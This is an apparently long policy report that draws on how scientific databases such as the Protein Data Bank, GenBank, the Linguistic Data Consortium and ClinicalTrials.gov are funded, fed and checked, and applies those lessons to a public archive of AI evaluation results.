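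Anyone can look up a single structure for free, but *Crystallography in Open Science and its open educational resources* notes that nobody can download the whole collection. The centre restricts redistribution because one subscriber could otherwise pass the data on to everyone else. The restriction makes new uses harder. AlphaFold2's makers could train their program on the entire PDB without asking anyone, whereas a team with a similar idea for small molecules would need the centre's permission.

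A free alternative, the Crystallography Open Database, lets people download everything but has only about 0.5 million structures. Bruno and Groom cite a study in which researchers first had to correct errors such as missing atoms, and the database yielded only 9% as many distinct molecular fragments as the Cambridge database. The paid database therefore has better coverage and quality for people who can get access to it. Part of its lead comes from having started decades earlier.

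The centre gave away access and discounts worth £609,659 in 2024, about 6% of its income, to reduce the number of people it excludes. Britain and Brazil have also widened access by paying for all or many of their universities to use the database. A January 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement website, records a public contract for which the centre was the only bidder, because it has exclusive rights to the collection. A government that buys access this way still funds the database, but has less bargaining power than one that chooses the database's host by open competition, as US agencies did for the PDB.

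Subscription income is not always steady. The centre's income grew from £7.2 million in 2020 to £9.7 million in 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history: The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre*. In 2024 it grew by only 1%, because many subscribers left and fewer new ones joined. The centre cut its staff from 112 to 101 and ended the year with a deficit of £444,861. But it had free reserves of £6.3 million, enough for about seven months of its budgeted costs. Harvard laid off FlyBase's staff within months of FlyBase losing its grant, so reserves of this size could allow a database to shrink instead of closing.

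### The Linguistic Data Consortium

The closest precedent for a shared AI testing resource is the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies recorded speech, text and translations to people who build and test language technology. In the late 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began giving several teams the same task and data. A neutral organisation then scored their systems by rules set in advance. The method worked well, but nobody had the job of storing the data and sharing it with other researchers.

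DARPA held an open competition and chose the University of Pennsylvania, which founded the consortium in 1992. DARPA's initial grant required the consortium to become self-supporting through fees, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022) by Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, who worked there. The Linguistic Data Consortium (2013) says it achieved this by 1995, with about two years of the five-year grant left. In 1994 it also signed a research agreement with NIST, and it has supplied data for NIST's language tests ever since.

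The membership fee is low because it covers only distribution. The government programmes that need a new dataset pay for making it, as Cieri, Reed and colleagues (2012) explain in *Twenty Years of Language Resource Development and Distribution*. Making a single dataset often costs ten to a thousand times as much as a year's membership. If government money for new data runs out, the consortium can still distribute the datasets it has.

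The consortium raised its standard fee only once in its first 30 years, in 2005. Adjusted for inflation, the fee in 2021 was 63% of its 1992 level. The dollar lost 48% of its value over that period, which implies that the 2005 increase was about a fifth. Members also got more datasets. The consortium released an average of 36 a year from 2004, twice as many as in its first eight years.

Under the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2026 Not-for-Profit Membership*, a standard member gets up to 16 datasets a year, and members can keep using the data they received even if they leave. This continued access is a safeguard because thousands of organisations would still have copies if the consortium closed. It also gives the consortium a reason to keep publishing, since members who already have the old datasets must find the next year's releases worth paying for.

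Universities and other non-profit members of the Linguistic Data Consortium may use its data only for teaching and non-commercial research, while companies that join as for-profit members keep commercial rights. A membership covers the whole organisation at no extra cost, according to the consortium's *Membership Benefits*, which makes it good value for a large university but poor value for a lone researcher. Between 2010 and early 2012, the consortium gave students 40 free datasets worth more than $40,000, a small number compared with the more than 84,000 copies it had distributed by then. It also offered discounts to researchers who couldn't pay.

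This arrangement kept funding fairly separate from test results. DARPA or another agency paid for the data, the consortium prepared it, and NIST ran many of the tests. A company being tested might have been a consortium member, but it paid the same fee whether its system did well or badly.

But the consortium's members had a strong reason to join that AI companies may lack today. In the early 1990s even the largest companies struggled to afford enough language data, so they needed the consortium to build their products. The biggest AI developers can now pay for their own tests. They would benefit from an outside test mainly because other people trust the result, so they have less reason to pay for one when they expect a bad score.

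### Gifts and pooled company money

Donations alone have rarely kept a database running. The Cambridge centre started asking for them on its website in late 2024 and had received nothing by the time of its annual report. Gifts from large foundations are more useful. Sweden's Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation funds the Human Protein Atlas, a map of where proteins occur in the body. In 2015, the Sloan Foundation paid for better subscription software for TAIR, which made it easier to collect regular income. A one-off cost like this suits a foundation that doesn't want to pay for the same database forever.

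Companies and public bodies can also pay into a common fund. The Structural Genomics Consortium, whose laboratories determine protein structures, has received money from drug companies including GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Novartis, and from the Wellcome Trust and Genome Canada. Gabella and colleagues report that the laboratories deposit every structure publicly and the companies get no early access. Nobody is excluded from using the structures, but the funders choose which proteins to study. An equivalent arrangement in AI testing would let companies choose the tests their own models have to take.

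### Who could pay for AI tests

Testing another model takes computing and staff time, while serving another reader of the published scores costs almost nothing. It therefore makes more sense to charge developers for tests than to charge hospitals and schools for reading the scores.

TAIR's compromise, in which data becomes free after a year, would not work for evaluation scores. A gene's function is still worth knowing a year after its discovery, but GLM-5.2 was its maker's newest model for only 59 days. Almost everyone choosing between AI models would have to pay or use out-of-date results. Delaying the detailed logs would do less harm, because researchers might study them for years.

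**Member fees** could pay for the archive. In return, members might receive the logs, help with running tests, and old test items that the platform no longer needs to keep secret. TAIR's $860,000 a year would more than cover the $600,000 cost of the four data specialists in the earlier example, but less than half of one new $2 million test. The Linguistic Data Consortium's division of costs therefore seems right for AI too, with public money paying to create the tests and member fees helping to pay for keeping and distributing the records.

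Relying on members would affect which models and subjects the platform covers. Insurers and hospitals would want tests of products they might buy, and few members would pay for tests in a language spoken mostly in poor countries. The staff would also need to give members something new every year. That would encourage the staff to publish regularly, but it might lead them to prefer several quick tests to one difficult test that takes two years to build.

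**Developer fees** resemble the fees that Dryad, a general archive for research data, charges researchers or journals to deposit a dataset. When Dryad introduced these fees, some researchers worried that they would discourage data sharing. Fees could also discourage AI developers from submitting their models for testing. If 20 developers split the cost of a $2 million test, each would pay $100,000, which a large company could easily afford but a university group that gives its model away probably couldn't. Developers who expected a low score would also have another reason not to take part, so the published results would make the field look better than it is.

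A smaller fee would reduce this problem. If the government paid to create the test, the platform could charge developers only the cost of running it, say $5,000 per model, and waive the fee for non-profit groups. The platform should be able to test publicly available models without their developers' consent or money, so that a company can't avoid a bad result by refusing to pay. Even small fees give the platform some reason to please its customers, particularly if a few large companies provide most of its income. The fee should therefore be the same whatever the score, and paying it should not give the developer any say over publication.

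**Philanthropic money** would let a platform test models whose developers can't or won't pay, and publish the scores for free. A foundation could also fund work that no member would buy, such as tests in neglected languages. But the staff would have to keep the foundation interested, and foundations tend to prefer starting new projects to maintaining old ones. A grant for a new test should include the cost of preserving its results for a fixed period, say ten years. At the PDB's preservation rate, that would add only $2,000 to the cost of a $2 million test, and at 20 times that rate it would add $40,000.

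## Rules and formats for submitting data

Besides money for staff and computers, an archive needs people to submit data. For nearly two decades, the PDB could only request submissions, not require them.

### From request to requirement

The reasons Berman and Burley mention for early deposits are the assurance that the data would never be lost, the chance to have somebody else check it for serious errors, and a wish to share it for the public good. But a laboratory could publish a paper about its structure and keep the atomic coordinates to itself, perhaps to get a head start on the next paper. By 1977, six years after it opened, the archive held 77 structures.

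In the 1980s some structural biologists began to worry that the field would lose valuable data. Fred Richards and colleagues organised a petition demanding that authors deposit a structure before they could publish it. A committee of the International Union of Crystallography drew up guidelines, which the union published in 1989. Most journals came to require a PDB identifier in any paper about a new structure, and many funders made deposition a condition of their grants.

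Journals could enforce this rule easily because biologists need published papers to get jobs and grants, and an editor only has to check that the manuscript contains a valid code. The archive grew from 957 structures in 1992 to 10,000 in 1999, though the rule was only part of the reason. Brighter X-ray sources and better detectors were also making structures much quicker to determine.

Once authors needed an identifier, the PDB could set conditions for issuing one. It began requiring X-ray measurements in 2008, 37 years after the archive opened. In 2010 it added chemical shifts, the basic measurements in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses strong magnets to study molecules in solution. In 2016 it added density maps from electron microscopes. A new archive can therefore start with modest requirements and add more later, although its early entries will remain harder to check.

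At first, GenBank's staff read journal articles and typed the printed sequences into a computer, rather than asking authors to submit them. The staff fell behind as sequencing got faster, and by 1984 a sequence took more than a year on average to get from an article into the database. Journals were also short of space, so authors left out stretches of DNA they considered uninteresting, and GenBank never received them.

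GenBank's staff asked journal editors for help, as Cinkosky, Fickett and colleagues explain in *Electronic Data Publishing in GenBank*. Many editors agreed to require researchers to submit their sequence data before publication, partly because the editors wanted to stop printing pages of sequence. By 1992 about 95% of the data came directly from researchers. The average delay had fallen to two weeks by 1990, even though GenBank was processing ten times as much data as in 1984.

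Cinkosky and colleagues also report that the cost of processing fell from about $10 to $0.10 per base pair. The $10 figure looks too high, since it implies that GenBank spent nearly $14 million on processing in 1984 and only $1.4 million in 1990. A large fall is still plausible, because researchers had taken over the typing and GenBank gave them free software that put their data into a form GenBank's computers could check.

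Journals were less useful to the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence all human DNA, because its laboratories produced usable sequence long before they had a paper to publish. In 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to put every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 base pairs into public databases, preferably within 24 hours. Funders including the NIH and the Wellcome Trust backed these Bermuda principles and expected the laboratories they funded to follow them. A few funders paid for nearly all the work, so a laboratory that refused had few other sources of money.

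Neither the threat of losing grants nor journals' deposit rules worked well on a private company. Celera was founded in 1998 to sequence the human genome with private money, so it had no public grant to lose. When it published its results in 2001, the journal *Science* let it keep the data on its own website, with restrictions, instead of depositing them in GenBank. Celera could negotiate an exception to a rule that ordinary authors had to follow because the journal wanted the paper.

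### Clinical trials and the limits of a legal duty

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical studies run by the National Library of Medicine, relies on a law that requires submission of results. Many of those who must submit have a lot to lose, because a bad trial can end a drug's chances of reaching the market.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires a trial's "responsible party", usually its sponsor, to register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov and submit a summary of the results. Detailed regulations have been in force since January 2017. The requirement applies to many trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices under the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists the main exemptions, which include the earliest drug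 trials (phase 1), small studies of whether a device is feasible, and studies that only observe patients.

The summary is due one year after the last participant's final visit for the trial's main measurement. Some sponsors can get up to two more years. Publishing a journal article doesn't satisfy the law, which requires a standard set of tables. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, a guide to an Oxford University website that monitors compliance, explains that journals often let authors misreport the outcomes they had planned to measure, and that articles report safety less completely.

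Many sponsors miss the deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, judged compliance "poor, and not improving". Their figures, as reported in Health Exec's *More than half of clinical studies fail to post results*, cover 4,209 trials that were due to report:

| Status in September 2019 | Trials | Share |
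|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 41% |
| Reported late | 964 | 23% |
| Had not reported | 1,523 | 36% |

In the newest official count, from 2026, the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely covered by the law and past their deadline. This is lower than the earlier 36%, but the FDA may have selected trials differently, so the drop isn't firm evidence of improvement. Delays also affect drugs already on the market. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, which took more than a year on average to be posted publicly.

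A legal duty to post results probably makes posting more likely. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of one class of diabetes drugs, found results for 110 of the 124 trials (89%) that were legally required to post them. Of the 687 other trials that had reached the same stage, 177 (26%) had posted results voluntarily. Trials covered by the law differ in other ways, such as having a link to the United States, so the duty may not explain the whole gap.

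### How the FDA enforces the law

The FDA begins enforcement with a warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does nothing, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can fine the sponsor. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial*, the maximum fine is $15,107 a day, and the government can also withhold grants. A sponsor that ignored a formal notice for a year could owe about $5 million.

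In practice, companies and researchers who fail to report trial results face little risk of a penalty. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counted 232 FDA pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no fines for any of those eight in July 2026. On 30 March 2026, FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The eight formal notices equal less than 0.3% of that number of trials. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

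Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines. The agency refused, citing its discretion, but began to publish its pre-notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. UAEM then contacted 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. The analysis had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this small rise came from the campaign.

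People disagree about why sponsors fail to report. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner in March 2026, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold think this explains a limited number of cases. In their experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible for reporting, and sometimes the sponsor no longer exists.

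The 2020 study partly supports the lawyers' view. Companies were more likely to report on time than sponsors outside industry and government, such as universities, and sponsors with many trials did better than those with few. A large company can employ people to file results. It also wants the regulator's approval to market its products, and Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* notes that sponsors of certain marketing applications must certify that they have complied. But a company with a good overall record could still withhold the results of a few failed trials, and those might matter most to patients.

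Outsiders also struggle to monitor compliance because ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't publish which trials the law covers. The Bennett Institute has to infer this from other data. Publishing a list of who owes a result, and by what date, would take the government little work, since it already has the information.

### File formats and identifiers

Requiring laboratories to deposit data in an archive is of limited use if each one describes its data differently. In the PDB's 1976 format, each atom had a line of 80 characters, and programs identified each value by its position in the line. The x coordinate, for example, was in columns 31 to 38. The atom's serial number had five columns, so the numbering stopped at 99,999. Some structures of ribosomes, the large molecular machines that build proteins, had more atoms than that, so the PDB had to split them across several entries.

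In the 1990s a working group of the International Union of Crystallography developed a replacement, the macromolecular Crystallographic Information File (mmCIF). Each value in an mmCIF file has a name, so the x coordinate is labeled "Cartn_x" wherever it appears in the file. A public dictionary defines every name and its relationship to the others, so programmers can look up any item they don't recognize. When scientists invent a new method, the dictionary's editors can add names for its measurements without changing the existing ones.

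The PDB didn't make mmCIF its master format until 2014. The 1976 format was extremely popular, and a laboratory that switched early would have had to rewrite its software for little immediate benefit. The US centre made the change easier by building its submission software around the mmCIF dictionary in the late 1990s. Depositors could then supply well-structured data without learning the format.

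A new archive should also choose an identifier format with far more codes than it expects to need. A PDB code has four characters, the first a digit from 1 to 9 and the others letters or digits. That allows at most 9 × 36 × 36 × 36 = 419,904 codes. The PDB has used more than half of them and has therefore defined a longer form. The change affects thousands of programs and databases built for four-character codes.

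### What could make AI companies submit results

AI companies announce models on their own websites, so they don't need a journal's approval. Like Celera, the largest companies also have no public grant to lose. Governments therefore need other ways to get these companies' results.

A procurement rule would be the closest equivalent to the journals' deposit rule. A government could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had deposited test results in a public archive, and a purchasing officer would only have to check the identifier. The rule should specify which tests to report, or a company could deposit only its best scores. It wouldn't apply to companies that sell nothing to the government, and an agency that badly wanted a particular model might waive it, as *Science* did for Celera's paper.

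**State laws** already require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

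These laws mainly produce documents, which each company writes in its own way. None of the three appears to require detailed test results in a common format or a shared archive. Adding that requirement would take fairly little extra work, since a company that summarises its tests must already have the results. The state should also publish a list of the developers the law covers, so that outsiders can see who hasn't reported. New York is well placed to do this because it registers those developers.

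ClinicalTrials.gov also suggests that large fines achieve little if officials rarely impose them. A state might do better with a small charge that starts automatically when a report is late. The deadline would have to be much shorter than a year, because AI models go out of date quickly. A state could make the results due on the day a model is released, when most developers have finished their tests.

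Voluntary agreements are quicker to arrange. A developer that lets a government institute test its model gets free expert help, much as early PDB depositors had their data checked for errors. But the developer can usually decline or withdraw, and one that expects bad results has the most reason to do so. An agreement to allow testing also doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish the results.

Congress is considering voluntary measures as well. The Resources for Evaluating and Documenting (READ) AI Models Act would direct NIST to run a pilot programme to develop standard templates and technical guidance for documenting AI models. The House Science Committee approved it 35 to 0. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, it must be reintroduced in the next one to proceed.

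The READ Act wouldn't require anyone to fill in the templates, but they are still a useful first step. A state or purchasing agency could require them later, just as journals began requiring PDB identifiers 18 years or more after the archive opened. An international union developed mmCIF, but one amendment to the Act bars "foreign countries of concern" from taking part in the pilot. If that keeps out Chinese developers, the templates may suit their models less well.

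The committee also approved, by 29 votes to 0, a bill for a voluntary programme through which people could report flaws in AI systems to a national database. Voluntary reporting may work better for flaws than for test scores, because people who find flaws in another company's product have less reason to hide them than its developer does.

### Shared formats for AI results

AI testers have a worse format problem than crystallographers had in 1976. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model that scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The groups behind the two reports had used different testing software.

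Even a simple formula can cause confusion if programs apply it differently. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A tester adds up the model's prediction errors to get a total loss *L*, then calculates *e* to the power of *L*/*N*, where *N* is the length of the text. Some programs count length in words and others in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The total loss was the same, and the scores differed only because the text had about 1.28 tokens per word. A reader who saw 5.47 for one model and 8.79 for another could easily conclude that the first was much better.

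Testing software already saves much of what a reader would need. Inspect, the British institute's free program, logs each run's task, model, settings, and scores, along with the input and reply for each question. But other programs save their results in incompatible formats, and many scores appear only in a paper or on a leaderboard.

Every Eval Ever is an attempt to bring AI evaluation results together in one format. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026, according to its guide *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. It consists of a schema, which is a list of named fields with rules for what each may contain, and a public collection of results that follow the schema. By 4 May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results from 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results had arrived in 31 formats.

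Its designers took ideas from earlier metadata standards and got comments from about 150 researchers. They included a field only if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for understanding or reusing a score, and they could expect others to report it in future. They also followed an approach that had helped mmCIF, writing converters that translate logs from Inspect and two other widely used programs so that testers can contribute without retyping anything.

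The schema requires very little, so that old and incomplete results can still go in. The gaps are large:

| Field | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the test data | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the margin of error | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature (how much randomness goes into replies) | 23% |
| Maximum length of reply | 23% |
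| Size of the model | 3% |

These averages give each of the 31 formats equal weight. If every result is weighted equally instead, the platform is missing or unknown for 98% of results. Rejecting incomplete records would have left the collection almost empty, so accepting them was sensible at the start. The PDB's history suggests announcing a date after which new records must include a few more fields. Every Eval Ever can't enforce such a deadline on its own because contributors don't yet need its identifier for anything, though a purchasing rule could change that.

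The coalition had to decide what an identifier should stand for. In its *Review summary*, one reviewer asks whether two tests of the same model with different settings should share an identifier, and another answers that every run will have its own. The database therefore keeps conflicting scores, including both scores for LLaMA 65B, and users have to work out which runs are comparable. PDB entries are easier to tell apart because each describes one structure from one experiment.

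Outside projects have started to use the schema. Drupal, which makes free software for websites, plans to store its own AI test results in it, with extra fields for its own needs. The schema is still weakest on tests that involve images or sound, several AI systems working together, or people's preferences. The dictionary behind mmCIF also had to grow as biologists adopted new methods.

### One record, field by field

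The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* includes a test of grok-2-1212, a version of xAI's Grok 2. Arcadia Impact ran the test using GAIA, a set of questions that an AI assistant answers by searching the web and using other tools. The model scored 0.038, or 3.8%. The table uses that record and describes what else another laboratory would need to repeat the test.

| Field | Entry | Reason |
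|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code for this run alone | Lets others cite the exact run |
| Tester | Arcadia Impact, a third party | Shows whom to ask, and whether they had a stake in the score |
| Model | grok-2-1212 | "Grok 2" could mean several versions |
| Access | Provider or downloaded copy, with dates | Providers can serve the same model differently |
| Test | GAIA, with its version and the question numbers | Testers may use only some of the questions |
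| Software | Inspect 0.3.87, with the version of the GAIA code | An update can change instructions or scoring |
| Instructions and tools | Full text of the instructions, tools available, and limits on steps and attempts | More tools or attempts can raise a score |
| Reply settings | Temperature and maximum length | A short limit can cut off a correct answer |
| Scoring | Accuracy from 0 to 1, higher is better; the rule for accepting an answer | Strict and lenient matching give different scores |
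| Result | 0.038, with the number of questions, number of repeats and margin of error | Shows how much of the score could be luck |
| Full log | Every question, reply, action and score | Lets others find where two runs diverged |

The number of questions matters here. A score of 0.03846 is 1/26 to five decimal places, and the hardest level of GAIA's public validation set has 26 questions, so the model probably got one of them right. No whole number of correct answers out of all 165 validation questions would give that score, so repeating the test on the full set would mean running a different test. With one success in 26, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. If the model got three right, or 11.5%, at a second laboratory, the two results would be compatible.

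Even a detailed record of an evaluation doesn't guarantee that a rerun will produce the same results. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores question by question with the published ones. On one benchmark, the software had picked different questions because the order of rows in the data had changed. On another, the official record for a model contained only empty replies, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but positive score. Ordinary randomness seemed to explain a third case, in which about 92% of the scores matched. Without the question-level logs, they would have seen only that some averages differed.

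GAIA results are harder to reproduce because web pages change, and a search next year may return different results. A second laboratory can still check the scoring without access to the model or the old web pages, by applying the same rule to the logged replies. If the test questions have to stay secret, the public record can include everything except the questions and replies, but outsiders then have to rely on someone with access to check those.

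## Checking, correcting and withdrawing entries

A depositor can fill in every field of a PDB entry and still submit a wrong structure. The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), the consortium of data centres that runs the archive, therefore checks each entry before releasing it. It also has rules for handling errors found years later.

### How the PDB checks a structure

Suppose a laboratory has worked out a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography. It grew a crystal of the protein, shone X-rays through it, measured how they scattered, and built an atomic model that explained the measurements. The laboratory uploads the model, the measurements and the metadata to OneDep, the submission system that all the centres share.

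OneDep first checks for simple mistakes. It has hard limits for some values, such as temperature and acidity, and soft limits for others, based on what is normal in the archive. In *Worldwide Protein Data Bank biocuration supporting open access*, Young, Westbrook and colleagues (2018) give the example of a number that describes how well repeated X-ray measurements agree. It normally lies between 0.01 and 0.2, so if somebody types 13 instead of 0.13, the software flags it.

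The software then examines the model's geometry, the quality of the measurements, and the fit between the two. Gore, Sanz García and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank*, describe the main scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clashscore | Atoms that sit too close together, per 1,000 atoms |
| Ramachandran outliers | Share of the protein's building blocks where the backbone bends in a very unusual way |
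| Side-chain outliers | Share of building blocks whose side branches point in very unusual directions |
| R-free | Mismatch between the model and measurements that the laboratory set aside while refining it |
| RSRZ outliers | Share of building blocks that fit the measurements around them poorly |

R-free is the hardest of these to improve by accident. A laboratory adjusts its model to match the measurements, and with enough adjustments the model can end up matching random noise. The laboratory therefore sets aside 5–10% of the measurements and adjusts the model using only the rest. R-free measures how well the model fits the set-aside measurements. If the model fits the others much better, it is probably overfitted. The PDB also recalculates the fit from the deposited files and prints its own figure beside the depositor's.

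Each report ranks the structure against the whole archive and against X-ray structures with a similar level of detail. A biologist can use the first ranking to decide whether to rely on the structure, and a reviewer can use the second to judge whether the laboratory did well with the crystal it had. An unusual value can be correct. For example, one amino acid in the protein annexin always counts as a Ramachandran outlier because it bends in an unusual way to help hold a calcium ion.

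People therefore have to interpret the results. The depositor must read and accept a preliminary report before submitting the entry. A curator then examines what software judges poorly, such as the chemistry of a drug attached to the protein. The wwPDB had 17 curators in 2018, and the archive received 11,641 entries in 2016, which is roughly three entries per curator per working day. An official report follows the curator's checks, and many journals require it with the paper. If no paper appears within a year, the depositor must release or withdraw the entry.

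The geometry of new X-ray structures has improved. Only 25 of those deposited in 2016, or 0.2%, had more than 5% Ramachandran outliers. But the improvement began around 2005, eight years before the PDB started producing validation reports, so better modelling software probably explains much of it. The geometry of drugs and other small molecules attached to proteins didn't improve in the decade that Gore and colleagues examined, and the PDB was still working out how best to check their fit to the data.

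### Who chose the checks

The wwPDB asked outside experts to choose the checks. It convened a task force on X-ray structures in 2008 and another on NMR in 2009, and helped set up a third on electron microscopy in 2010. The X-ray group published its recommendations in 2011, and the first reports based on them appeared in 2013.

The electron microscopists had a harder job because their field was young. The PDB held only about 250 of their structures in 2010 (Kleywegt, Adams and colleagues, 2024, *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation*). The first group made preliminary recommendations and listed questions that needed more research. One recommendation was to split the images into two halves at the start, build a separate map from each, and see how closely the maps agree. A second group met in 2020 to update the advice. It suggested trying out new checks with software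 developers and expert users, and showing other users only the checks that had proved reliable.

AI testing is at a similar stage to electron microscopy in 2010. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A testing platform could start with a few checks that most experts accept and set a date to review them.

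### Twelve fabricated entries

In 2006 *Nature* published three models of C3b, an immune system protein, from different laboratories. One (PDB code 2HR0) differed in shape from the other two and had some physically unlikely features. It came from H.M. Krishna Murthy's laboratory at the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

Other crystallographers downloaded and reanalysed the X-ray measurements for 2HR0. The model, the measurements and the published statistics agreed with one another, so a check of the fit alone would have found nothing wrong. But the molecules lay in layers with wide gaps between them, and nothing seemed to hold the layers together. Protein crystals also contain a lot of water, which affects the X-ray pattern in a recognisable way, but the measurements showed no trace of this effect. Murthy and three colleagues replied in 2007 that fragments of another protein probably bridged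 the gaps, and they stood by their data.

The university investigated with the help of independent protein scientists, according to Grant's *Crystallographer faked data*. In December 2009 it asked for 12 PDB entries and ten papers to be withdrawn. The US Office of Research Integrity investigates misconduct in research funded by federal health agencies. In April 2018 it announced its own finding that Murthy had falsified or fabricated 11 structures, which appeared in 12 PDB entries and nine papers. For six of the 11, the X-ray measurements were false too. The government barred Murthy from federal contracts and grants for ten years.

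Kleywegt and colleagues report that this case led directly to the PDB's rule that depositors must submit their measurements. Somebody who wants to fake a structure can adapt plausible atomic positions from a similar protein, but under the rule they must also invent thousands of measurements that include the effects of water and of an imperfect crystal. Murthy's group had deposited the measurements for 2HR0 two years before the rule, and those measurements provided much of the evidence against the structure.

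A voluntary system would probably have missed other bad entries. Gore and colleagues cite an earlier finding that crystallographers were less likely to deposit their measurements when their models had a poor R-free, which made those models harder to check.

The PDB's rule covers only processed measurements. Laboratories are encouraged, but not required, to deposit the original X-ray images somewhere. A forger who knew about the missing water could have added its effects. In Singh Chawla's *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent Structures* (2023), the chemist François-Xavier Coudert says that checks would probably miss a carefully designed, physically realistic fake, although making one is difficult.

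Stored measurements can also be rechecked when somebody invents a better check. In *Editorial*, Harrison, Simpson and Weil (2009) reported at least 70 falsified structures of small molecules in one journal, mostly from 2007. Ton Spek had discovered the problem while testing the journal's checking software on files from back issues.

### Withdrawing an entry

The PDB took more than eight years to withdraw all of Murthy's entries:

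| Date | Entries withdrawn | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 1 | Journal retracted the paper |
| February 2010 | 3 | Journals retracted the papers |
| January 2016 | 1 (2HR0) | *Nature* retracted the paper |
| May 2018 | 7 | Request from the Office of Research Integrity |

The delay follows from the archive's rules. The wwPDB will withdraw an entry if its author asks. If anyone else asks, including the author's employer, the wwPDB waits until a journal has retracted the paper or a government agency has published a formal report. This protects depositors from rivals and means the archive's staff don't have to judge misconduct. But seven false structures remained in the archive as ordinary entries for more than eight years after the university disowned them.

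Entries are usually withdrawn because an author has built a better model, not because of fraud, and a new entry replaces the old one. The old entry must include the reason for its withdrawal, and its files remain available. PDBj's *Obsolete*, the Japanese data centre's page on 2HR0, gives the reason and offers both the model and the measurements for download. Readers of an old paper can therefore still find the data it relied on. The PDB also recalculates its validation reports every year and keeps the older versions in annual snapshots.

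A database can warn users about a suspect entry much sooner if it doesn't have to withdraw the entry first. In 2022 a study linked about 800 chemistry papers to a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of made-up research. The Cambridge Structural Database put warnings on 992 structures from those papers. Singh Chawla reports that by April 2023 it had formally retracted only 209 (21%), because it waits for journals to act and some journals have no interest in retracting anything.

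### Wrong labels that spread

In GenBank and UniProt, a protein's sequence may be right while the label describing its function is wrong. Most of the proteins in these databases have never been studied in a laboratory, so a program typically copies the label from a similar protein that already has one.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often such labels were wrong. They checked 2005 entries for 37 well-understood families of enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, in Swiss-Prot, its computer-annotated partner TrEMBL, GenBank's protein collection and KEGG. Swiss-Prot had almost no errors in most families. In the other three databases, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups containing these families. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* explains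 that the usual mistake was to name a specific function when the evidence supported only a general one.

These rates are old and come from well-studied enzymes, so they may not apply to a whole database today. Laboratory tests suggest that error rates are higher in some less familiar groups. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes tests of 122 proteins from one class of enzymes. Some carried out reactions that didn't match their labels, and the researchers inferred that at least 78% of the class might be mislabeled.

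Copying makes wrong labels hard to remove. If protein A has the wrong label, a program may copy that label to B and later from B to C. Correcting A then leaves B and C wrong. A biologist who looks up all three before the correction may also take their agreement as confirmation, although all three labels come from one mistake. A database can record where each label came from, so that a correction to A can also be applied to B and C.

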